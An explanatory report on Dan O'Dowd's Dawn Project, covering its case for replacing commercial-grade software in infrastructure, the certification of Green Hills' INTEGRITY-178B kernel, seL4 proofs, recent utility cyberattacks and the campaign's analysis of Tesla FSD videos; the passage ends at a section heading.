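# The Dawn Project's case for replacing commercial-grade software in safety-critical systems, and why it began with Tesla

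## What does the Dawn Project want, and how does it expect to get it?

The Dawn Project is an American campaign to replace the software that runs power grids, water plants, hospitals and cars. Dan O'Dowd founded it in 2021. Most people first heard of it on January 16, 2022, when it ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* against Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance package that steers, brakes and navigates but requires a human driver to supervise. O'Dowd still runs Green Hills Software, which he co-founded in 1982. The company sells operating systems and programming tools for embedded systems, the computers inside machines such as aircraft and cars.

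*NYT Ad Claims FSD Beta Would Kill Millions* (Mihalascu, 2022) quotes the campaign's website, which gives its mission as "making computers truly safe for humanity". According to the site, computers became a "grave threat to humanity" once people connected them to the internet, along with every device that lives depend on. The site describes O'Dowd as "the world's leading expert" in software that "never fails and can't be hacked", and lists the Boeing 787, the F-35 fighter, the B1-B bomber and NASA's Orion spacecraft among the projects that use his operating systems.

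Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people. Commercial-grade software is O'Dowd's term for products built for features, speed and cost, such as Windows, macOS and Linux. He objects to utilities, hospitals and carmakers using commercial-grade products for safety-critical work. He wants software that rules out both bugs and break-ins.

### The argument, step by step

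In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. O'Dowd took the outage as a small sample of what an enemy could do on purpose, and wrote an op-ed about it, International Policy Digest's *Cyberattack Nightmare Looms Due to Software Flaws*. Put together with his interviews, it yields an argument in five steps:

1. **Critical systems run on commercial-grade software.** O'Dowd writes that healthcare, transport, the power grid and the financial system all run on Windows, Mac and Linux, which nobody designed for such work.
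2. **Connecting those systems to the internet lets one attacker harm many people at once.** An attacker could disable the grid, change the chemical balance of drinking water or take down hospitals. O'Dowd calls the connected systems "weapons of mass destruction" and speaks of potentially millions of casualties.
3. **Better software already exists.** Military and aviation customers have used it for decades, and O'Dowd says he has spent forty years writing it.
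4. **Operators won't pay for it unless someone compels them.** Upgrades cost a great deal, and regulators move slowly.
5. **So the law should require it.**

The op-ed gives the first three steps almost as they appear here. The fourth comes from TWiT's *How Dan O'Dowd Designs Software That "Never Fails"*, a summary of a podcast interview in which O'Dowd blamed cost, regulatory inertia and a "checkbox mentality" among operators who do the minimum the rules require. An AI system wrote the summary and a person reviewed it, so its wording is weaker evidence of O'Dowd's views than the op-ed. The fifth step is partly an inference. O'Dowd writes that "we must demand" secure and reliable software wherever lives depend on it, and that the country should apply its nuclear standards to infrastructure, but he names no statute, regulator or penalty. Still, it's hard to see what else he could mean, since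 someone has to enforce a standard that operators refuse to adopt by choice.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is a large part of what makes the Dawn Project's case persuasive. The government insists on extraordinary standards for the software in warplanes and nuclear weapons because a failure there could kill enormous numbers of people. The project argues that the grid and the water supply deserve the same standard if their failure could do the same. This seems reasonable given the consequences, but the comparison is weaker on feasibility. A nuclear bomber has a single owner with a very large budget and the power to give orders, while American water systems belong to thousands of separate utilities, many of them tiny, with no one in command of them all. Templeton (2022), in *Dan O'Dowd is the billionaire who says our cars & infrastructure are horribly vulnerable*, an account based on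 long conversations with O'Dowd, points out that armed forces can make their people follow security procedures in a way that civilian organisations can't. Templeton adds that most breaches begin with human error or with an attacker tricking an authorised user, and that software flaws are a less common way in.

### The 2004 dispute over Linux

O'Dowd made a version of this case eighteen years before the Tesla advertisement. On April 8, 2004, he told a defence-industry forum in McLean, Virginia, that Linux had no place in weapons systems. Linux is open source, meaning that anyone may read its code and volunteers around the world contribute to it. According to Green Hills Software's *Using Linux Software in Defense Systems Violates Every Principle of Security* (2004), O'Dowd warned that foreign intelligence agencies could use fake identities to slip hostile code into it. He noted that one Linux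 supplier had development centres in Moscow and Beijing, and that the research organisation Mitre had counted 251 uses of Linux and other open-source software in the Defense Department. Planners had already picked Linux for the Army's Future Combat System. He said that safer products were on sale, designed for Evaluation Assurance Level 7, the top grade under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for checking security claims.

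A series of white papers followed. The third, which Green Hills Software (2004) announced that May as *Linux Security: Unfit for Retrofit*, contains the reasoning most relevant to the later campaign. Suppose a defence contractor locked away a copy of Linux and had vetted staff check all of it for sabotage. O'Dowd put the cost of a thorough security evaluation at more than $1,000 per line of source code, based on his company's experience with aviation certification. Checking an operating system with millions of lines would therefore cost billions of dollars. He concluded that nobody can add high security to a large general-purpose system afterwards, so the only course is to use something else. The Dawn Project prefers replacing infrastructure software to repairing it for the same reason. At that rate, evaluating a million lines of replacement code would cost roughly a billion dollars, though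 many buyers could share the expense.

Long before the Dawn Project existed, two well-known academics independently supported O'Dowd's main point, that general-purpose operating systems don't belong in critical systems such as power plant controls. InformationWeek's *National Security Experts Voice Concerns Over Operating Systems* (2004) quoted Eugene Spafford of Purdue University, then an adviser to President Bush, and Cynthia Irvine of the Naval Postgraduate School. Spafford thought developers should keep Linux, Windows and Solaris out of the control systems of tanks, bombs and aircraft, and said he "would be scared to death" to be near a power plant that used such a system for its most safety-critical controls. Irvine wanted "high-assurance" systems, whose developers can demonstrate that the code contains no sabotage, and said that parts of the national infrastructure needed them too.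 The article doesn't report either expert saying that Green Hills should supply the alternative.

The industry was much less friendly. Bill Weinberg of MontaVista, a Linux supplier, replied that open-source projects don't accept whatever code people submit, and other defenders of Linux said that thousands of reviewers made it almost impossible to sneak in hostile code. Spafford answered that those reviewers could miss a subtle flaw if they lacked the training or the motive to look for it. Inder Singh of LynuxWorks said that O'Dowd's speech was exaggerated and played on paranoia about terrorism and communism.

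Neil Henderson of Mentor Graphics had a better objection. Green Hills sells compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run, and Henderson asked what would stop one of its own employees from planting a back door through them. The question is awkward for O'Dowd because his speech had relied on Ken Thompson, the creator of Unix, who once hid a back door in that system and concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not create yourself." That warning also applies to Green Hills' customers, who didn't create its code. Thompson's story supports checking every supplier independently and doesn't favour any one of them. In O'Dowd's favour, he named other systems as safe besides his own, from Wind River and from LynuxWorks, one of the companies he was attacking.

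In 2004 O'Dowd was worried about sabotage by contributors to weapons software, whereas the Dawn Project is concerned with ordinary bugs and remote break-ins in civilian systems. His list of unsuitable products also grew. In the white paper he compared Linux unfavorably with Windows, saying that Linux had had more of the most severe vulnerabilities in each of the previous ten years. By 2024 he was listing both as unsuitable.

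### From persuasion to pressure

A theory of change describes the steps by which a campaign expects its actions to achieve its goal. O'Dowd hasn't published one under that name, but most of it can be pieced together from his interviews.

O'Dowd told Templeton that he had tried for years to convince carmakers, some of them his own customers, and many government agencies that secure software was possible. They answered that it wasn't practical and wasn't going to happen. People had warned him "a million times" that his claims sounded too extreme, but he said he had tried the humble way first and nobody had paid attention, so he was left with the grander claims. This led him to start the Dawn Project, with newspaper advertisements and a plan to recruit top programmers and train them in his methods.

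| Link in the chain | Stated or inferred? |
|---|---|
| Private persuasion of carmakers and agencies failed | Stated, to Templeton |
| Bold public claims will get a hearing that modest ones did not | Mostly stated: O'Dowd says modesty failed |
| Public alarm will push lawmakers and regulators to act | Partly stated: the TWiT summary speaks of reform and public pressure but describes no mechanism |
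| New rules will make operators pay for better software | Inferred from the op-ed and from O'Dowd's view of operators |
| A team trained in Green Hills methods will build it | The team is stated; that it could meet the demand is inferred |

The first two links are about O'Dowd's own experience, and there's little reason to doubt them. The argument depends more on the later links, which have less support. If operators treat regulation as a list of boxes to tick, they may treat new regulation the same way, unless the new standard can't be satisfied on paper. O'Dowd presumably thinks military-style certification is such a standard, but whether it is depends on how Green Hills' methods and certificates work in practice. One team, however good, would also face hospitals, pipelines, grids and waterworks, all running different equipment. The op-ed doesn't cover who should go first or who should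 pay.

Most of the public argument has been about two features of the plan. The campaign began with a car company, though its larger complaint is about infrastructure, and it isn't a non-profit, so critics have accused O'Dowd of a conflict of interest. He also wants to keep black-box AI out of critical systems. Black-box AI is software, usually a trained neural network, whose decisions its makers cannot trace to rules they wrote.

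### How bad is the threat?

When O'Dowd wrote the op-ed, he had mostly warnings to cite, but there have been attacks since. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, had told Congress that Chinese hackers were positioning themselves on American infrastructure to "wreak havoc" if China chose to strike. The Environmental Protection Agency had warned, in O'Dowd's summary, that over 70% of American water systems were vulnerable.

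In December 2025 hackers attacked Poland's energy grid, and Britain and EU states blamed Russia's FSB security service. If the attack had worked, 500,000 people could have lost power in winter, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). In the summer of 2026 hackers attacked a series of American water utilities. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US* (Jones, 2026) reported that Iran-linked groups were suspected and that support was growing for stricter oversight and more money for utilities. That July, hackers with apparent links to Iran forced a small British power facility to shut down for four days, though officials said the attack reached only one site (Jones, 2026, *UK power facility disabled for days after suspected state-linked cyberattack*).

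The latest development is probably the most worrying for safety-critical software. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported on December 4 that the group behind the earlier water attacks had moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety processes, in a campaign against the water and energy sectors of the United States and Britain.

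AI has made such work easier. On December 5 the FBI announced that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes tools that automate much of an intrusion, from scouting the target to stealing its data. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks of this kind, some on infrastructure organisations.

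This evidence confirms that infrastructure is under attack and that some attacks succeed. The worst confirmed outcome above is one small power facility shut down for four days, which is far short of millions of casualties. O'Dowd could reply that he is describing a war, and that states save their best attacks for one. That is plausible but very hard to test in advance.

### Would replacing the software help?

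On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's view that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Good practice here means routine steps such as keeping devices up to date, limiting who has administrator access, and backing up data.

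If that's right, an operator with a limited budget should fix these things before it replaces any operating system. It also suggests that replacement alone would leave attackers many other ways in. The NCSC's example is a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an AI tool can now find in minutes. An attacker with a stolen key can get into well-written software too. The water industry's problems look similar. Starks (2026), in *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks*, lists the weaknesses that worry the head of the sector's threat-sharing centre: industrial equipment exposed to the internet, vulnerable controllers (the small computers that work pumps and valves), insecure connections through outside contractors, and poor security habits at smaller utilities. Of these, only the vulnerable controllers are clearly a software-quality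 problem.

Replacing the software would also take time. Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argued in 2026 that most small utilities and hospitals can't afford the safest technology, and that some of their industrial equipment is decades old and far harder to replace than an office program. He would start by limiting the damage an attack could do, by unplugging what doesn't need to be online, practising manual operation and fitting physical safeguards that hackers can't reach. This is compatible with O'Dowd's second step, which says the danger requires both vulnerable software and an internet connection. Cutting the connection is often quicker and cheaper than replacing the software. Corman still concluded that the country needs both approaches. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) likewise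 proposes stronger defences for large utilities, hands-on help for small ones and federal support for both.

But the NCSC's finding is weaker evidence against O'Dowd than it first appears, because it describes only what attackers have needed so far. Attackers use easy methods while those still work, so the record of past break-ins can't show how well commercial-grade software would hold up if everyone blocked them. AI is also getting better at the harder methods. On December 1 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the testers had not planted a flaw in the exercise for the models to find. The NCSC advised organizations to expose less to the internet and to patch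 within hours. That would be hard for a small waterworks, and software with far fewer flaws would need far fewer emergency patches.

Security practice also does little about bugs that cause failures without an attacker, as in the CrowdStrike outage. Skinner noted that outages hit Microsoft platforms and several federal agencies weeks before the FBI's December warning, and that officials attributed most of them to technical faults. The "never fails" half of the Dawn Project's demand is aimed at such failures, and the NCSC's finding doesn't address that half.

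The NCSC and O'Dowd largely agree on why the weak software is there. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November 2026 that organisations had for decades "got away with doing tech on the cheap". Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, also quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, who had written a year earlier that "we know how to build secure products and services" but that the commercial incentives to adopt them are too weak. Whitehouse's argument is close to O'Dowd's third and fourth steps and comes from an agency with nothing to sell, although "secure" is a weaker claim than "unhackable". So far, the British government has responded with a plan to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. Such liability would put the cost on the companies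 that make the software and let them choose how to improve it, whereas under O'Dowd's plan the law would set the standard and operators would pay to meet it.

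## Can software be built that never fails and cannot be hacked?

O'Dowd says he can write unhackable software, but his explanation of how is more modest than the Dawn Project's slogan. "We can't make all code reliable—it's just too much," he told *ENGenious*, a Caltech engineering magazine, in an interview titled *Alumni Profile*. He would find the few percent of a system's code that is critical, get that part right, and accept that the rest will sometimes fail.

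### The Green Hills method

In a car, the code that works the brakes is critical, unlike the code that plays music. According to TWiT, O'Dowd's programmers avoid practices known to cause bugs when they write critical code, several people review every component before release, and the work costs thousands of dollars per line. Many coding standards for cars and aircraft also ban risky practices, such as requesting extra memory while a program is running, because the request might fail at a dangerous moment.

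O'Dowd told Templeton that testing can't prove software secure and that only the way people develop it can. He's right about testing, because even a small program can get into more situations than anyone could try, and an attacker only needs one that the testers missed. His claim about development is more doubtful, because careful people following good rules still make mistakes.

### How a separation kernel contains a fault

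Sorting the code doesn't help much if a bug in the music player can still affect the brakes. A separation kernel is supposed to prevent that by keeping programs in isolated compartments, called partitions. Green Hills makes one for aircraft, INTEGRITY-178B, which was evaluated by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), an American programme managed by the National Security Agency (NSA). According to NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008), an engineer writes a fixed configuration file that defines the partitions, the memory and other resources each one gets, when each one runs, and which may communicate.

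Suppose a carmaker runs the entertainment system and the brakes on one processor, in separate partitions. The configuration lets the brake partition send the car's speed to the screen and allows no messages the other way. An attack might then go like this:

1. A hacker exploits a bug in the entertainment system and takes complete control of its partition. The kernel does nothing to prevent this.
2. The hacker tries to overwrite the brake program. The processor checks every memory access against limits that the kernel has set, and blocks this one.
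3. The hacker tries to starve the brakes of computing time by running endless calculations. When the entertainment system's time slot ends, the kernel interrupts it and runs the brake program.
4. The hacker tries to send a false braking command. The configuration contains no channel for it, so the kernel refuses.
5. The driver may lose the radio and the map, but the brakes still work.

This protection fails if the kernel has a bug or the engineer makes a mistake in the configuration file. It also weakens if the carmaker lets drivers choose a braking mode on the touchscreen, because the entertainment system then needs a channel to the brakes. A hacker can send forged messages through that channel, and the brake program has to reject them itself. The kernel also cannot correct errors in the brake program.

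### What the certificates covered

Green Hills Software (2008) announced that INTEGRITY-178B had reached EAL6+ and said that INTEGRITY made possible control systems "that cannot be hacked". Green Hills Software (2011) announced a second EAL6+ certificate, for a newer version. NIAP's findings were narrower than the 2008 claim about hacking, including those in its *Validation Report Green Hills Software IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2011).

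| | 2008 certificate | 2011 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Version | IN-ICR750-0101-GH01_Rel | IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel |
| Hardware | One model of circuit card with a PowerPC 750CXe processor | The same card and processor |
| NSA break-in tests finished | August 2008 | January 2011 |
| Must the buyer trust other devices connected to the card? | No | Possibly some of them |

Both evaluations assumed that the buyer would physically protect the hardware, employ trustworthy people and have a trained person write the configuration. The product had no file system or user logins, and the tested set-up excluded device drivers (programs that operate attached hardware) that run with the kernel's privileges. NIAP said its reports were neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

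Within those limits, the testing was thorough. Green Hills had tied its automated tests to written requirements and checked that they exercised every instruction and every decision in the code. The contractor SAIC reran all of them, read their source code and added a few more. Then the NSA's specialists tried to break in. Green Hills' chief technology officer said they had the kernel's source code (Schnakenburg, 2009, *An interview with Green Hills Software's CTO David Kleidermacher*). They concluded that the kernel could resist a highly capable attacker. Few commercial products have had comparable testing, though a failed attack can't prove that every later one will fail.

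Both NIAP reports state that the product doesn't technically satisfy any Evaluation Assurance Level, because the NSA's rulebook for separation kernels, called a protection profile, used its own mix of requirements. Kleidermacher explained that the profile dropped a couple of EAL7's requirements and added dozens that the Common Criteria didn't contain. NIAP's formal finding was "High Robustness", though "EAL6+" is a fair shorthand.

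The last row of the table is the most interesting because the first evaluation seems to have missed a hardware dependency, even at this level of scrutiny. In 2008 NIAP reported that the card's security didn't depend on other devices sharing its connection. In 2011 it reported that, with the same model of card, the buyer might have to trust some of those devices because of how the hardware worked. It also warned that the tested set-up left the L2 cache, a kind of fast memory, switched off. Buyers would probably want it on for speed, but turning it on might have "serious implications" for security. One worry was covert channels, which are hidden routes by which one partition can leak information to another.

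The 2008 certificate expired on July 20, 2012, and is now archived, according to *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*, an entry in the sec-certs certificate database. The entry lists one update, in 2009, for hardware used in the F-35. The certificate was most likely archived because it expired, and nothing in the entry suggests a flaw in the kernel.

By then the government had also withdrawn the profile, which sec-certs' *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* lists as archived on September 1, 2011. In *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations*, the NSA blamed difficulties with cost, complexity, scale and keeping certificates up to date when it applied the profile to complex commodity computers. According to Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), the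 NSA still called separation kernels "sound design choices for security-critical systems", but it would stop certifying operating systems by themselves and look at whole systems instead.

A spokesman for SYSGO, a German competitor, told Aviation Today that as far as his company knew, nobody had maintained the certificates since, so the certified versions still contained any flaw discovered later. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills called this "technically correct" but irrelevant. He said Green Hills updates the code for its customers and gives them security evidence to the same standard, and that no vulnerability in INTEGRITY-178B had ever been published. That's a good record, though outsiders have far less opportunity to look for flaws in a closed product than in Linux.

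### Flaws outside the kernel

Other INTEGRITY products have had serious flaws. In 2019 researchers at the security company Armis disclosed eleven vulnerabilities, named URGENT/11, in the network software IPnet. CISA's *Interpeak IPnet TCP/IP Stack (Update E)* lists INTEGRITY versions from 2003 to 2006 among the affected products. IPnet itself had three of the eleven flaws, and the worst scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity because it could let a remote attacker run code. Earlier that year, INCIBE's *CVE-2019-7713* (2019) described another 9.8 flaw, in a remote-login program from the same supplier running on INTEGRITY 5.0.4.

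Neither notice mentions INTEGRITY-178B, and according to CISA's *Interpeak IPnet TCP/IP Stack (Update D)*, Green Hills reported that IPnet was a third-party add-on. These cases therefore don't refute O'Dowd's claims about his kernel. If a device ran IPnet in its own partition, the kernel should have confined the intruder there. But the intruder would still have controlled the network software, which may be enough to cause harm if the device's main job is sending commands to a pump. O'Dowd warns that third-party code brings hidden flaws into otherwise careful projects.

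Victor Yodaiken, who ran a rival company selling a Linux-based system, anticipated this kind of problem in *Thoughts on secure operating systems* (2004). He pointed out that a certificate for one product gives buyers no information about the company's other products, and that even military projects often buy the ordinary version. Kleidermacher later confirmed that many customers stayed with the uncertified version because it shared the same kernel technology. The Dawn Project would have to make sure that the software hospitals and utilities bought had itself been certified, and wasn't just another product from the same company.

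### What a mathematical proof adds

The best evidence that O'Dowd's ambition is achievable for a small program comes from outside his company. seL4 is an open-source kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of C code. Its Australian developers wrote a precise description of what the kernel should do. By 2009 they had proved that the code follows that description in every possible case, and a computer had checked each step of the proof. Several common kinds of bug are impossible in the proven code, provided that some assumptions hold:

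- The processor and memory behave as the proof's model of them says.
- The start-up code and the small parts written in assembly language, which the original proof didn't cover, are correct.
- The compiler translated the code faithfully. Later work removed this assumption for some processors by checking the translated program directly.
- The description captures what the users actually need.

Later proofs showed that seL4 can keep partitions apart if engineers configure it properly. The proofs don't rule out timing leaks, in which the time operations take reveals information about one program to another.

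Green Hills also used formal proof. Kleidermacher said that the company had proved its security policy mathematically and analysed every line of the kernel. Anyone can download seL4's proof and rerun the check, whereas NIAP's detailed evidence for INTEGRITY-178B is proprietary. Green Hills' critics asked in 2004 why customers should trust the supplier, and an open proof partly answers that question.

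DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested seL4 in a situation much like the car example. It gave hired hackers full control of one partition on an unmanned Boeing helicopter, and they couldn't break out to disrupt the flight. This is good evidence for the design, but it comes from one aircraft and one team of attackers.

### What it would cost

O'Dowd puts the cost at $1,000 a line, and a modern car is often said to contain about 100 million lines of code. The last column below is based on a carmaker spreading the cost over 25 million cars, or five million a year for five years.

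| What gets the expensive treatment | Lines | Cost at $1,000 a line | Cost per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kernel | 10,000 | $10 million | $0.40 |
| 3% of the car's code | 3 million | $3 billion | $120 |
| All of the car's code | 100 million | $100 billion | $4,000 |

Rewriting everything would cost far too much at these prices, but protecting a small core looks affordable. O'Dowd similarly argues in the ENGenious interview that any product able to kill large numbers of people probably belongs to an industry big enough to pay. The separation kernel makes the saving possible because it lets the rest of the code stay as it is. Without the kernel, a fault anywhere in the 100 million lines might reach the brakes, so all of them would need to be rewritten. Green Hills advertises that INTEGRITY can run Windows or Linux inside a partition, which makes the Dawn Project's talk of replacing commercial-grade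 software sound more drastic than it needs to be.

The table leaves out some costs. If the true price is several thousand dollars a line, according to TWiT, every figure rises in proportion. Kleidermacher said that the first certification evaluation took from 2005 to 2008 and cost millions of dollars. He expected later ones to be much easier, because the company could reuse its proofs on new hardware and would mainly have to recheck parts such as device drivers. Yodaiken worried that customers of a stripped-down operating system might have to write the missing pieces themselves, and might do it badly. A small waterworks is more likely to have that problem than Boeing is.

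### Objections from other experts

Moshe Shlisel runs GuardKnox, an Israeli company that secures cars, and worked on fighter-jet software and the Iron Dome missile-defence system. He respects Green Hills and works with it, but he told Templeton that "the defense line will always be penetrated" and that engineers should design on that assumption. O'Dowd's method partly shares this assumption, since the engineer in the car example expects someone to break into the entertainment system. The two men disagree about whether engineers may exempt the kernel from it.

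Mark Miller, chief scientist at the software company Agoric, called "Zero Risk" "security snake oil". He argues that a carmaker relying on a supplier's security can't fully judge whether to trust it without learning as much as the supplier knows, which would remove much of the benefit of delegating the work. He thinks people can manage this problem but never solve it.

O'Dowd's answer to both men is that the "standard wisdom" is wrong, and that experts have stopped looking for perfect security because they believe it is impossible. seL4 gives him some support, since its developers achieved for a small kernel what many people had thought impractical. But it doesn't justify calling software "unhackable" without qualification, because the proof depends on the assumptions listed above. No one has a comparable proof for a whole car or power station.

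The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents, argued in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (2008) that for most systems, mistakes in specification and management do more harm than faulty code. In a specification error, the program does what its designers intended, but they intended the wrong thing. Perrow's examples include the Ariane 5 rocket, which blew up in 1996 after engineers reused navigation software from a slower rocket. In another, a soldier in Afghanistan changed the battery in a GPS device, which then reset the target of an air strike to his own position. For management errors, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot air defense system failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The developers had already written a fix for the bug, but it arrived a day late. Restarting the computer would also have worked, but nobody had done so.

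A perfect kernel would have prevented none of these. O'Dowd does address management, since he wants engineers to refuse to build dangerous products even if they lose their jobs. He offers less on specifications, and even a flawless proof shows only that the code matches its specification.

Perrow also partly agrees with O'Dowd. He thought the biggest cyberterrorism threat to infrastructure was faulty code combined with tightly integrated designs, in which trouble spreads easily between parts. He wanted companies to build modular systems, and separation kernels are one way to do that. But he also cited research that found Linux more modular than commercial rivals, which does not help O'Dowd's long campaign against Linux.

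O'Dowd's track record can't settle the question, because much of it is secret. He told Templeton that he had spent 25 years on fighter jets and classified nuclear programmes, and that his customers can't or won't discuss the results. According to TWiT, he also says that nobody has breached his system despite open challenges to hackers. That may well be true, but secrecy would hide failures as well as successes, and a spy agency that found a way in would have good reason not to disclose it.

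### Cheaper routes

Some improvements cost far less than $1,000 per line of code. For example, O'Dowd himself advises companies not to connect a device to the internet if they can't make it safe.

Another approach is to write new code in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which prevents many of the errors that let attackers corrupt a computer's memory. The worst IPnet flaw and the remote-login flaw were both such errors. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in safer languages and left most of the old code alone. This challenges O'Dowd's view that nobody can add high security to a large system afterwards. Android is still far from unhackable, but it got much safer without a complete rewrite. Memory-safe languages don't catch mistakes in a program's logic, so software for brakes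 would need other safeguards too.

AI may change the costs further. In the final of a DARPA contest in August 2025, AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. Repairs at that price could help operators who will never be able to afford military-style software. But they fix only the bugs the tool finds, and attackers can search with similar tools.

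Using AI to write proofs is more promising for O'Dowd's purposes. The original seL4 proof took around 20 person-years. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, that comes to $4 million, or a little under $500 for each line of the kernel. AI models in 2026 can write long machine-checked proofs, so this cost should fall. The checking program rejects an invalid proof whether a person or a machine wrote it, so engineers could use AI without trusting it or putting any black-box AI into the finished product. People would still have to decide what the software should do and describe it correctly. A cheaper proof wouldn't have prevented the Ariane 5 failure, because the specification had been written for another rocket.

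## Why did the campaign start with Tesla?

O'Dowd had been worried about vulnerable software since about 2015, but he only heard about FSD towards the end of 2021, when someone told him about the videos Tesla owners were posting of their test drives. He watched some and wondered, "Can this be true?" He told this story in Vice's *The Billionaire Running for US Senate to Ban Elon Musk’s Self-Driving Cars*, an interview from his 2022 Senate run that covers most of his reasons for starting with Tesla.

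He had nothing against the company's cars. He owned three Teslas, had driven nothing else for eleven years, and thought Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system for motorways, was reasonably good. But he called FSD "the worst piece of safety-critical software I've ever seen". He said that even Windows 3.0 crashed only about twice a day. *Industry experts cast doubt over controversial Tesla Full Self Driving failure tests* (Askew, 2022) quotes a later television advertisement in which he called FSD the worst commercial software he had ever seen.

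He also objected to Tesla giving unfinished FSD software to about 100,000 customers on public roads, and told Vice that he would have accepted ten or fifty professional test drivers. He called FSD "the poster child" for bad safety-critical software, and said of the wider problem, "I can't take on everybody at the same time."

### From cars to power grids

On April 19, 2022, O'Dowd announced that he was running for the Senate "to make computers safe for humanity". According to The Truth About Cars' *California Tech Mogul Launches Senate Run to Destroy Tesla* (2022), he called Tesla's "reckless deployment" of FSD "the first danger I am tackling". He planned to address power grids and hospitals later.

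O'Dowd's argument for linking Tesla to hospitals and the power grid is mostly about how companies write software. He gave Vice the example of an October 2021 FSD update that made cars brake for no reason. Tesla withdrew it, fixed the bug within hours, tried the new version in a few cars around Fremont, California, and sent it to 10,000 customers the next morning. O'Dowd said this would horrify any safety engineer, because a fix often breaks something else. He would have tested new braking software for weeks, in Alaskan cold, desert heat and mountain air. He thinks Tesla was following the usual Silicon Valley method, which he considers tolerable when a failure means restarting a laptop. In his view, the same method produced the software that now runs hospitals and the grid.

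Dan O'Dowd also applied his infrastructure argument to Tesla in a CNBC interview. He said that all Teslas run the same software, so a hacker who could break into one could take control of a million, according to Tesla North's *CEO Who Targeted Tesla in NYT Ad Admits to Having ‘Financial Interest’*.

The point about updates applies well to other safety-critical systems, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. The videos support the wider case less, because they mostly show FSD misjudging traffic, a task that a computer controlling a water pump doesn't have. They don't show a hacker or a crashed operating system. Tesla's cars run a customised Linux, as Mihalascu noted, but replacing it with INTEGRITY wouldn't have kept FSD out of the wrong lane.

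O'Dowd took Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, "Unsafe at Any Speed", as a precedent. He gave his first Senate advertisement the same title and told Vice, "He wrote a book. I write TV commercials." Nader's opening chapter attacked a single model, the Chevrolet Corvair, and a year later Congress passed a safety law covering every car. O'Dowd needed public concern to spread much further, from one company's cars to other industries.

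### The video analysis

The January 2022 *New York Times* advertisement drew on The Dawn Project's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Safety Analysis* (2022). The project found 54 videos of owners' test drives and graded 21 of them against California's driving test, which allows up to 15 minor errors and no critical ones. Critical errors include disobeying a traffic signal and forcing other road users to take evasive action. The project also counted "likely collisions", in which the car would almost certainly have hit something if the driver hadn't intervened.

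| | FSD version 8 | FSD version 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | December 2020 | September 2021 |
| Videos graded | 6 | 15 |
| Driving time | 2 h 16 min | 4 h 51 min |
| Critical errors | 33 | 34 |
| Likely collisions | 9 | 8 |
| Average time between critical errors | 4 min 8 s | 8 min 34 s |
| Average time between likely collisions | 15 min 8 s | 36 min 25 s |

The campaign's best-known figures, a critical error every 8 minutes and a likely collision every 36, come from the last column.

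Videos like these are good evidence that FSD made serious mistakes in ordinary driving. Nine of the version 10 videos lasted longer than 11 minutes, and each contained at least one critical error. Biased selection could explain that only if clean drives of that length were common and the project missed nearly all of them. It is much more likely that FSD in 2021 needed constant supervision.

The exact rates are much less reliable. Nobody knows how many drives the owners recorded and never posted, or whether they chose difficult routes. The videos could make FSD look worse or better than it was, because an alarming drive may attract more viewers, while an admirer of Tesla may prefer to post a smooth one. O'Dowd stressed that the people filming were "fanboys", which would suggest that FSD was even worse than it looked.

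Mihalascu accused the project of cherry-picking. The project had taken some precautions, such as avoiding videos with strongly positive or negative titles and using as many different channels as it could. But it graded only 2 of the 18 videos it found for the newest version in the sample, and the grader wasn't a trained driving instructor. All eight likely collisions for version 10 came from five videos of version 10.2. Even if the videos had been a random sample, eight likely collisions would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every 18 minutes to one every 84 minutes.

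A better method is to drive a known distance and count every intervention. The research company AMCI Testing later did this over more than 1,000 miles in California. According to Quartz, its drivers had to take over more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles. That is once every 26 minutes at 30 miles an hour, the speed The Dawn Project assumed in its calculations. The result supports the view that a driver couldn't safely look away, although AMCI tested a later version of the software and not every intervention prevents a crash.

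The project's analysis also included a forecast that the campaign rarely mentioned. Likely collisions had become 58% less frequent in about nine months. The project calculated that if this continued, FSD would match human drivers in 7.8 to 8.8 years, or around 2030. The forecast is little more than a guess because it is based on only 17 likely collisions.

### Would millions die every day?

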